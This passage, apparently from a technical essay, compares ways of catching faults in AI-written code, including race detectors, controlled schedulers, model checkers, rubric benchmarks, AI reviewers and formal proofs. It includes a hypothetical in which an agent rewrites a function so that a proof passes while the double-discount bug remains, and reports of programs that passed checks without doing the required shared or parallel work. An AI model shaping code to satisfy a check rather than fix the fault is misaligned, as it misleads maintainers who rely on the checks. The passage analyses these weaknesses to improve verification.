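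To expose a race, the test still has to use two threads, which the agent's tests do not. Google says that ThreadSanitizer has no false positives but catches a bug only if the test makes the racing accesses in different threads. Go's *Data Race Detector* says that the tool finds races only in code that runs, and suggests also running the program under a realistic workload.

The detector can even miss a race in code that does run. Suppose thread A adds 1 to a total without a lock, and then takes a lock to write to a log. Thread B takes the same lock and adds 1 to the same total. Whether the detector reports the race depends on which thread goes first:

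| Order during the test | Link between the two additions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes, then B starts | A adds, A releases the lock, B takes the lock, B adds | no report |
| B finishes, then A starts | none, because A adds before it takes the lock | race reported |

Race detection also typically multiplies memory use by 5 to 10 and running time by 2 to 20, according to *A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang* (2022). Go lets developers exclude tests that take too long under the detector, so a passing run may not cover the whole suite.

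Like the vehicle tracker, the version of `redeem` with two locks has no data race, so a race detector would report nothing even if both customers got the discount during the test. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes a more serious example from SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. The engine keeps a list of code blocks, which threads access only under a lock, and an atomic flag that records whether the list has anything in it. If the flag is false, the engine skips a safety check on memory accesses.

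In the harmful order, the main thread removes the last block, releases the lock and pauses before setting the flag to false. A second thread adds a new block and sets the flag to true. The main thread then resumes and sets the flag to false, although the list is no longer empty. The next out-of-bounds memory access skips the check and crashes the program. Every access used a lock or an atomic operation, but the list and the flag should have changed together.

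### Choosing the order of the threads

With a race detector, the operating system still determines the order in which threads run. A controlled scheduler pauses the threads at certain steps and picks which one runs next. It can record its choices so a developer can replay a failing run.

In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Musuvathi, Burckhardt and Kothari (2010) proposed a thread scheduler that guarantees a minimum chance of triggering a bug. They define a bug's depth, *d*, as the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to find it. An order violation usually has depth 1, because it only requires one step to come before another. The double discount has depth 2, because each customer's comparison must come before the other customer's addition.

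The scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that is not waiting. At *d* − 1 randomly chosen steps, it moves the running thread to the bottom of the order. With *n* threads and *k* steps in total, the probability that one run triggers a bug of depth *d* is at least

1 / (*n* · *k*^(*d*−1))

Take a test of `redeem` with two threads and 1,000 steps. One way to trigger the double discount is to start thread A first, which has a probability of 1/2, and demote it between its comparison and its addition, which has a probability of 1/1,000. Thread B then redeems the code, and A adds 1 on the basis of an out-of-date comparison. Multiplying the two gives 1/2,000. (The real chance is about double, because the same thing can happen with B first.)

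| Depth | Minimum chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,000,000 | about 6 million |

These chances do not depend on how busy the machine is, so a project can run the tests on a quiet CI server. But they apply only if the test's input reaches the bug, and they fall quickly as the bug's depth increases. Musuvathi and colleagues suggest that many real bugs have a small depth, which fits the earlier finding that most bugs need only a few steps in a particular order.

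REINS, by Zhang and colleagues, adds a language model agent to this kind of scheduler. The agent reads the code, guesses where a bug might be and gives the scheduler a few events to run in a set order. On the SpiderMonkey bug, the agent's first plan made the main thread overwrite the flag, but every run ended normally because another update corrected the flag before any thread read it. The second plan set the order of four events and caused the crash.

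They compared REINS with other schedulers on 1,500 bugs planted in versions of 15 programs, with five hours for each version:

| Method | Bugs triggered |
|---|---|
| REINS, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 769 |
| SURW, which samples orders of selected events evenly | 731 |
| RFF, which uses earlier runs to guide later ones | 645 |
| Random priorities, set for depth 10 | 489 |
| Random choice at every step | 439 |
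| Random priorities, set for depth 3 | 413 |

Even the best method missed almost half the bugs, so passing under a controlled scheduler does not prove that the code is correct. Random priorities come with a guarantee, but they were not the best method in practice. REINS had a small lead over SURW but used up to 153 million input tokens for one version of a program.

These tools can still find bugs in code that has passed CI for years. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a controlled scheduler to run 2,664 existing tests from Kafka, Lucene and Guava, three widely used Java projects. The tests normally pass, but 371 of them (about 14%) failed under certain thread orders. Many tests failed for the same reason, and the researchers reported 18 distinct bugs. Developers had confirmed 16 of them.

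The danger to users is probably smaller than the 14% suggests. With one search method, 204 of the 363 failing tests depended on timers, and Li and colleagues warn that some of those failures may be highly improbable in practice. Other failures were clearly real, such as one in Kafka where two threads could try to close the same stream at once because the code did not hold a lock from checking the stream's state to changing it. The bug had been there for about four years, and the project already had tests that could trigger it.

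Fray switches threads only at synchronization operations, so it can miss bugs that depend on a data race. Six of the seven bugs it missed in one benchmark depended on data races. Projects therefore benefit from using it with a race detector.

### Simulating the rest of the system

Some failures depend on slow networks, clocks or crashed machines as well as on threads, as AWS found with DynamoDB. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, often tests a whole running system because unit tests cannot express many of these hazards.

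Deterministic simulation makes such failures repeatable. Developers replace the clock, the network and other sources of chance with simulated versions. A single starting number, the seed, determines how these simulated parts behave. One seed might delay a message until after another machine has restarted. If that run fails, rerunning it with the same seed reproduces the failure.

*Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST* (Wickström, 2025) describes building a test system inspired by this method for Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Users had reported corrupted conversations and an agent that seemed to spin forever. Wickström writes that reproducing such problems by hand was "usually somewhere between impractical and impossible."

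Each seed still tests only one sequence of events, and the simulated network can fail only in the ways its developers have thought of. The program must also send all its messages and read the time through components that the developers can replace, which is easier to arrange in a new project than an old one.

### Model checking

A model checker tries to explore every order in which a program's threads can run. At each point where several threads could run next, it saves the program's state and runs one thread, then returns to that state and runs each of the others. If two orders lead to the same state, it explores what follows only once.

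This saves an enormous amount of work. A thread with 10 steps can be in 11 positions, from not started to finished. If the program's data depended only on the threads' positions, the checker would have to visit this many states:

| Threads of 10 steps | Possible orders | Combinations of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184,756 | 121 |
| 3 | about 5.6 trillion | 1,331 |
| 10 | about 2.4 × 10⁹² | about 26 billion |

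But ten short threads already produce 26 billion combinations, and different data values add more. To limit this growth, called state explosion, users test with few threads and short loops, and stop the search at a set depth or time. For the inputs in the test, a clean result covers every order within those limits if the search finishes, but only the orders it reached if it stops early.

Model checkers also need the test to say what counts as wrong. Suppose a test makes two threads redeem a code with a limit of 1, using the faulty version with two locks, in a language that all the tools support. As before, the test has 1,000 steps:

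| Method | If the test checks only that the program finishes | If it also checks that just one customer gets the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | passes | almost always passes |
| Race detector | passes | almost always passes |
| Random priorities, set for depth 2 | passes | fails in at least 1 run in 2,000 |
| Completed model check | passes | fails |

The model checker reaches the execution order that grants two discounts, but it reports nothing without the extra check in the test, because a double discount is neither a deadlock nor an exception.

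### CONCUR

*CONCUR*, the March 2026 benchmark that the vehicle tracker came from, applies a model checker to AI-written programs. Huang and colleagues took 43 problems from a Java textbook and added 72 variations, which a Gemini model wrote and they checked by hand. They gave all 115 problems to 23 models, with limits on the number of threads and loop iterations.

If a program compiled, the researchers ran it in Java PathFinder, a model checker, to look for data races, deadlocks, uncaught exceptions and threads that never got to run. They limited the search to ten times the depth their own solution needed, and the configuration they print stops it after nine seconds. A program passed only if it compiled and the checker reported no problem.

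On the first attempt, GPT-5 passed 77.4% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.1 67.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 66.1%. With three attempts per problem, GPT-5 produced at least one passing program for 91.3% of them. The extra attempts would help a developer only if the developer could tell which program was right.

The paper's error table gives this breakdown of the first attempts:

| Result | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
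|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 89 | 78 | 76 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Data race | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Uncaught exception | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Did not compile, or used only one thread | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checker stopped early | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Failed, but missing from the error table | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Huang and colleagues do not explain the missing failures. They say they recorded every type of error in each program, so the table should list at least as many errors as failures.

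The programs on which the checker stopped early are a bigger problem for the ranking. The checker or its environment may have caused the early stops, and the researchers acknowledge that such cases can be inconclusive. They counted these programs as failures because the checker had finished on their own solutions. If all of these programs were correct, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would tie at 93 out of 115.

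Some of the programs that passed were wrong. The researchers inspected 115 of the 829 programs that passed on the first attempt, across all the models, and confirmed 106 as correct. Of the other nine, four passed the wrong values between threads, two ended threads improperly, two had threads that never interacted, and one had incomplete classes. In one of these programs, each thread created its own copy of an object they were supposed to share, so the threads had no shared data to race on. Because the inspection covered only programs that passed, it does not show how many correct programs the checker rejected.

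The problems are also much smaller than most pull requests. When Li and colleagues tried Java PathFinder on the 2,664 tests from real projects, it could not run any of them because it did not support all the Java features the tests used. The three models in the table are now out of date, and they had to write each program without compiling or testing it.

### The missing comparison with ordinary tests

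*CONCUR* does not report how many of the rejected programs would have passed ordinary tests, so we can't tell from it how much a model checker would add to CI. Some of the data races it found might cause a failure once in 100,000 runs, but some of the exceptions may occur every time. One deadlock shown in the paper seems to come from a program that never shut down its worker threads. The checker found it along a single path, after 26 states, and an ordinary run would probably have hung too.

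The table does set a rough upper limit on how many programs could have passed ordinary tests and failed because of a concurrency error. Of GPT-5's 115 programs, 26 failed. Two of those did not compile and one used a single thread, which leaves at most 23, or 20% of the total. The eight deadlocks and data races make up 7% of the total. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%, and no later study appears to narrow it down.

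*Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (Bantel, Roth and colleagues, November 2026) uses a setup closer to how agents work today. Agents running five open-weight models wrote 175 C++ programs for mathematical calculations, and could compile and test them as they worked. Of the 108 programs that the agent built at least once, 90 passed the final check. Of the 67 that the agent never built, 5 passed. Models that can test their work might therefore do better on *CONCUR*'s problems too.

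But Bantel and colleagues judged the programs by their output at seven thread counts from 1 to 64, and did not use a race detector. They examined 42 programs that did not build, timed out or gave wrong results, and traced only two of these failures to missing or incorrect dependencies between tasks. In one, the agent had to declare which blocks of a matrix each task used, so that tasks sharing a block would run in the right order. It instead declared the variables holding the blocks' addresses, so nothing enforced the order of the tasks.

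Two failures out of 42 could mean that agents seldom make such mistakes, or that the output seldom reveals them. Seven of the programs that passed did no parallel work, although the task required it. They gave the right answer with 64 threads available because they used only one.

### Real projects and newer models

There appears to be no published estimate of how often agents' pull requests to real repositories contain concurrency errors. CodeRabbit reported that such issues were about twice as common in AI pull requests, but it based this on an AI reviewer's comments, not on failed runs.

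There is some evidence on newer models, but it has similar weaknesses. Sonar's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* reports about 350 concurrency issues per million lines of code from GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 165 for GPT-5.5. Sonar sells the tool that produced these counts. The tool matches code against rules without running it, so it can flag code that may never fail in practice. For example, Sonar's *GPT-5.5’s biggest blind spot* warns about locks on objects that unrelated code might also be using. A model that uses threads more often could also trigger more warnings, even if it uses them just as correctly.

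DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench* is a benchmark of about 200 real concurrency bugs in four languages, and was still under development in July 2026. It is designed to test whether agents can find, trigger and repair these bugs, but not how often they introduce new ones.

Newer models can find errors of this kind in code written by experts. In *Mizzle* (2026), researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 a guide and some worked examples, and asked it to examine Saturn, an OCaml library of data structures for concurrent programs. It found two bugs, wrote a script to reproduce them and proved they were real. One bug let a queue report that it had room when it was full, if another thread had added an item but had not yet updated the marker for the end of the queue. REINS does not look for errors like this, where the program gives a wrong answer and keeps running. The researchers do not know how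 many bugs the agent missed in Saturn, and they did not test whether it avoids such mistakes in its own code.

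## What rubrics, AI reviewers and proofs can detect

Even a completed model check would not flag the shop's duplicate function `_clean` or its unrequested `dry_run` option, because neither makes the program behave incorrectly. Maintainers who want to reject such additions automatically have to write down what they expect of a change besides correct behaviour. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark lists these expectations separately for each task.

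### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Lu and colleagues at Cognition released the first version in June 2026. It has 150 tasks, which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote based on their own repositories. The agent receives a short task description and the project's guidelines on tests and style. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

Each task has a rubric, which is a list of rules for a good solution, and several kinds of grader check those rules. The table applies them to the agent's original discount-code patch, using rules that the shop's maintainer might have written:

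| Grader | How it works | Result for the discount-code patch |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Runs tests that the agent has not seen | Passes if the tests make one call at a time |
| Commands | Runs the project's build, linter and style checks | Passes |
| Agent's tests on the old code | Runs the agent's new tests without its fix, and they must fail | Passes, because codes never ran out in the old code |
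| Scope limits | Checks which files changed and by how many lines, sometimes with a language model to check what kind of change it was | Passes unless a rule forbids new options |
| Language-model judge | Compares the patch with a rule written in plain English | Fails if the rule is to reuse `normalize_code` |

Hidden tests can be unfair, like the one in SWE-bench Verified that required a function named `get_annotation`. For some tasks, Lu and colleagues have a language model adapt the tests or the surrounding code to the names and error messages in the agent's solution. This lets correct solutions pass when they differ only in such details, but the model must not change the expected behaviour. If it changed an expected `True` to `False` in a test of the shop's pagination function, the faulty function would pass.

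Running the agent's tests on the old code reveals any that don't check the fix, because those pass with or without it. But it does not show that the tests are thorough. Both of the agent's tests for `redeem` fail on the old code, yet they would still pass if `uses[key] += 1` in the new code were changed to `uses[key] = 1`. Mutation testing would reveal this gap.

Scope limits work best against sprawling patches. A list of permitted files would stop an agent from renaming the table `uses` across nine files. But the special cases for student and weekend codes add only four lines to one function, so they would pass any reasonable size limit.

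The judge can check that the code uses `normalize_code` only because the maintainer knew about that function and wrote a rule for it. With only a general rule about reusing existing code, the judge would have to find the function on its own.

The maintainer marks each rule as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the rules it satisfies. Suppose a patch fails only the rule about `normalize_code`, which carries a fifth of the weight. It scores 80% if that rule is a non-blocker and zero if it is a blocker.

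### The LOG_WARNING task

Lu and colleagues describe a task from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in the project. The function adds the prefix `warning:` and always prints to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

Some warnings run over several lines. With the messages shortened, this is the form that the maintainer required, followed by the form that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote:

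```cpp
// required
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// written by the agent
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same text to the same place and no test of the output can distinguish them. But the agent's version relies on `LOG_WARNING()` always printing to standard error. If the project later sent warnings to a log file, the first line would go there while the second still appeared on the screen. The rule was a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

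A score of zero seems harsh here, because a maintainer could correct the patch in a minute and the task description was unclear about how to print the later lines of a long warning. A patch can therefore score zero either because it broke the program or because it needed one more review comment.

### Scores and merge rates

In October 2026, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score:

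| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in the company's comparison.

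These scores are not merge rates. Suppose five attempts at a task score 100%, 80%, 60%, 0% and 0%. The average score is 48%, but 60% of the attempts satisfied every blocker. A model that scores 45.5% must have satisfied every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more.

Even the share of patches that satisfied every blocker is not a merge rate, because the graders apply rules that maintainers wrote in advance. A maintainer reading the patch might object to something the rules left out, or might merge it after a small correction. It is also hard to know what score to expect from a person, but 100% is probably too high, since METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches they reviewed.

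Adding blockers lowers scores even if the models have not changed. If an agent satisfies each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 60% of tasks with ten blockers and 49% of tasks with fourteen. Scores also depend on the software that runs the model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the models in that version ran in different agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's own Devin.

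### Thoroughness and the reference solutions

Many of the rules in version 2.0 concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the task description leaves out but a competent programmer could infer from the code. For example, if the description reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, a thorough agent would fix both. In the shop, such a rule would catch a fix that stopped customers from ordering −3 mugs in the cart but not on the "buy again" page.

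In a study of security patches, Mierczuk and colleagues found that models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code paths, which is outside evidence that agents need this kind of check. But a thoroughness rule can conflict with a scope limit. If the shop's maintainer had allowed changes only to `cart.py`, the graders would reject an agent that also corrected `reorder.py`. To set fair rules, the maintainer has to know that both files need correcting.

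Cognition also revised many of the reference solutions. The reference differs from the change that the project merged in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's audits frequently found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and one found a security vulnerability, which the company reported to the maintainers. These corrections reduce the risk of repeating the mistake in the FLAWED study, where the graders relied on a faulty official fix. They also make the benchmark stricter than the projects, so some merged changes would presumably fail it.

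Outsiders cannot easily check whether the rules are fair, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them. The company also sells a coding agent, and its own researchers approved every task.

Lu and colleagues state FrontierCode's main accuracy claim inconsistently. In one place they say its false positive rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Elsewhere they say it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. Those errors would also include rejecting correct patches. Suppose a benchmark wrongly accepts 20 patches and wrongly rejects 20. Cutting only the wrong acceptances by 81% would leave about 24 errors, while cutting all the errors by 81% would leave about 8.

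### Asking an AI reviewer to find the fault

A rubric detects only faults that somebody anticipated. AI reviewers can look for others, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests how well they find logic bugs. A logic bug, such as the missing "Next" link in the shop's list of orders, breaks a rule the program should follow but often causes no crash or other obvious sign of failure.

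The researchers compared four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, guesses where it might break a rule and tries out inputs.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model argues step by step that the code follows the rule, and looks for a step that fails.
- In fuzzing, a tool runs the program on a large number of generated inputs. Here the model helped by writing checks for wrong results.
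- In symbolic execution, a tool replaces the input with unknowns and works out which values would lead the program to each result. Here the model guided the tool.

In the main test described in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), researchers took 21 known bugs from the database SQLite, the compression programs zstd and Brotli, and image-png, which reads and writes images. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. A bug counted as found if the model supplied an input on which the old and fixed versions behaved differently. Each method had three attempts per bug.

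In the blind trials, the model had to work out for itself which rule the code might be breaking. In the informed trials, the researchers told it the rule:

| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

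Even the 13 bugs for symbolic execution mostly came from the model's reading of the code, since the tool confirmed only two of them.

Giving the model the one rule that the code broke nearly doubled what code review found. A project's full list of rules would probably help less, because it wouldn't show which rule was broken. Still, the result suggests that a maintainer should tell an AI reviewer what must always be true, such as that a discount code with one use left can give only one discount.

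The detection rates are uncertain because there were only 21 bugs. Blind code review found 11 of them (52%), with a 95% interval from about 32% to 72%. Newer models did better at the same task. According to a Russian news report, *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the newer models recalled some of the old bugs.

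The researchers also found new bugs, including some that depend on the order of events. In Caliptra, an open-source hardware security module, an attacker could replace the firmware after the system had checked it but before it loaded. The shop's `redeem` has the same flaw, since it relies on a check whose result may be out of date. A macOS bug let any local user take full control of the computer, and Apple attributed it to a race condition. These cases show that AI reviewers can find concurrency errors, but not how many they miss.

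### False alarms

The 21-bug test does not measure how often the model reported bugs that did not exist. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, and wrong guesses did not lower its score. A maintainer would have to investigate each wrong guess.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer general rules from a program's names, comments and documentation. A tool then generated inputs to try to break each rule. For the shop's order pages, a suitable rule is that a customer who keeps clicking "Next" must eventually see every order. The code breaks this rule for about one in ten order counts, so the tool would soon find the bug that the agent's three tests missed.

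The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged that 56% described real bugs, but only 32% described bugs that were both real and worth reporting. When they had the model rank its reports, 86% of the highest-ranked ones described real bugs.

In one false alarm, the agent assumed that a function for calculating the date of Easter must always return a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. The agent's assumption was sensible but wrong for this program, and only the maintainers could determine whether the behavior was a bug.

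Later models raise fewer false alarms in at least some settings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 possible vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.8%. But another 21,119 had no outside review as of May 2026, and a smaller share of those may be real if the most convincing ones were reviewed first.

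A reviewer can also raise a false alarm because it has read too little of the program. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, gives the example of a function that does not check whether its input is within bounds, which is harmless if every caller already guarantees that it is. The database company Materialize reports in *Finding Bugs using LLMs* that Claude Opus 4.7 raised fewer false alarms than its predecessor because it checked whether a bug could really occur. But the newer model used far more tokens and found no more bugs in the company's limited trials.

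### Whether reviewers share blind spots

Besides raising false alarms that waste a maintainer's time, reviewers can all miss the same bug, which then reaches users. Huryn (2026) tested how well models catch bugs, working outside the AI companies, by planting 105 bugs in two real codebases and asking 43 models to find and fix them. Most were old bugs that the projects had once fixed, and the test suites passed with all 105 in place. The results list 29 of the bugs as "survivors", which probably means no model fixed them.

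Different AI models can find very different flaws in the same code. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 examine the same three open-source projects. After removing repeats and false alarms, Echo had 121 possible issues. All three models found one of them, two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the other 100.

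We can use this overlap to estimate how many issues all three models missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many tagged animals they catch again. The models found 100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1 = 143 issues, counting repeats, or about 48 each. Each pair of models shared about 8 issues on average, so each model found about one in six of the issues another had found. If each also found one in six of all the issues, there were about 300, and the three models together found roughly 40% of them.

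This rough estimate assumes that the models found similar numbers of issues and that all the issues were equally hard to find. The true total would be higher if some issues were much easier to find than others, and it could be lower if many of the 121 were not real bugs. Two runs of one model can also find different bugs, so the low overlap does not prove that the models tend to miss different kinds of bugs. But it does support de Icaza's practice of using reviewers from two companies.

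Echo's study compares reviewers with each other, so it cannot show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. The FLAWED study cannot show this either, because its graders relied on a faulty official fix that may have misled any reviewer. To measure this tendency, researchers would need to have each model review its own faulty patches and those of other models.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

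A proof can rule out a fault for every input, which no reviewer can do by trying examples. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Each is a small program that passes an input to the library, so that a fuzzer can try millions of inputs and look for crashes. Claude instead proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, while Dijkstra's multiplier had only 2⁵⁴. Rocq, a separate program, checked every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

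EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the proofs. They cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Most personal computers use other processors, so they run different machine code. The figure of 239 is not a success rate, because Claude repaired some bugs along the way and could not prove some of the programs it tried.

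A proof of this kind would not detect the bug in the shop's pagination function, which returns the wrong answer for a customer with 21 orders but does not crash. It would also miss the double discount, because that bug needs two threads to occur.

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from rules specific to one program. Memory safety is universal, so Anthropic could apply the same standard to 123 libraries without asking their maintainers what each function was for. The rule that a discount code must run out is specific to the shop. Some fuzz tests can include program-specific rules as assertions, for example that decompressing a compressed file must give back the original, and the proofs would then cover those rules too.

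### When the specification is wrong

To prove something about a discount code, somebody first has to state the rule precisely. Suppose the shop asks an agent for a proof that the recorded uses of a code never exceed its limit. The agent's original `redeem` would fail, because two threads can raise the count to 2 when the limit is 1. The agent might then change the function like this:

```python
def redeem(code):
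    key = _clean(code)
    if uses[key] >= limit[key]:
        return False
    uses[key] = min(uses[key] + 1, limit[key])
    return True
```

The function now never records more uses than the limit, whatever order the threads run in, and a proof checker would accept a proof of that. But two customers can still pass the comparison before either use is recorded. Both then get the discount, and the shop records only one use. Checking the proof would not reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in the rule being proved. The rule should limit the number of calls that return `True`.

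A proof can also succeed because its assumptions are impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to formalize the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

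Tolmach and Klaus sell verification services, so they have an interest in stressing how hard this is, but they also cite other researchers' results. In one benchmark, models described real systems in a formal language with almost perfect syntax, but only about 46% of what they wrote matched the code. In another study, models that judged AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. A person therefore needs to check both that the specification is right and that the formal description matches the program.

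Checking the specifications can still be much less work than checking the proofs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. They report about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proofs. Those lines still take effort, and in Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the main human bottleneck was getting the definitions into a form that people could check.

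Bugs can also lie outside what a proof covers. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with a machine-checked proof. The runs exposed no memory errors in the program's own code, but they led to the discovery of two bugs outside the scope of the proof. Gunton's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) discusses a bug in another system that researchers had only partly verified.

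A formal description of software can be a good way to find bugs even if it contains mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of one of the company's software kits. This led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions, but those fixes do not show that the remaining code is correct.

### Which faults each method detects

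In the table below, "detected" means the method finds every such fault within its stated limits, and "partly" means it finds only some. The table leaves out mutation testing, which scores tests rather than patches.

| Method | Wrong behaviour | Duplication | Excess scope | Concurrency errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests in CI | Partly: only for the inputs tried, and only if the expected values are right | Missed: a copy behaves like the original | Missed: a working extra feature fails no test | Partly: only if the harmful order occurs during the test |
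| Clone detector | Missed: it compares code without checking results | Partly: short or heavily rewritten copies escape | Missed: a new feature may resemble nothing in the project | Missed: it ignores the order of steps |
| Race detector | Missed: it does not check results | Missed: copies cause no data race | Missed: extra features cause no data race by themselves | Partly: it finds data races in code that runs, but not the double discount with two locks |
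| Completed model check | Partly: it covers only the inputs and rules in the test | Missed: a copy breaks no rule about behaviour | Missed: a working extra breaks no rule about behaviour | Detected: it covers every order within its limits, if the test states the right rule |
| Limits on files and patch size | Missed: a small patch can be wrong | Missed: a copy can be two lines long | Partly: they stop sprawling patches but not small special cases | Missed: a race can fit in one line |
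| Maintainer's rubric for one task | Partly: hidden tests cover what the maintainer anticipated | Partly: somebody has to know about the original | Partly: somebody has to anticipate the kind of addition | Partly: it needs a suitable test or rule |
| AI reviewer | Partly: Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of 21 logic bugs without a hint | Partly: it has to find the original function | Partly: it can spot an unrequested option but may not know what the project wants | Partly: it has found real races, but nobody knows how many it misses |
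| Machine-checked proof | Detected: it covers every input within its limits, if the specification and model are right | Missed: a correct copy satisfies the same specification | Missed: extra features can satisfy the specification too | Partly: it helps only if the model includes several threads, which Anthropic's did not |
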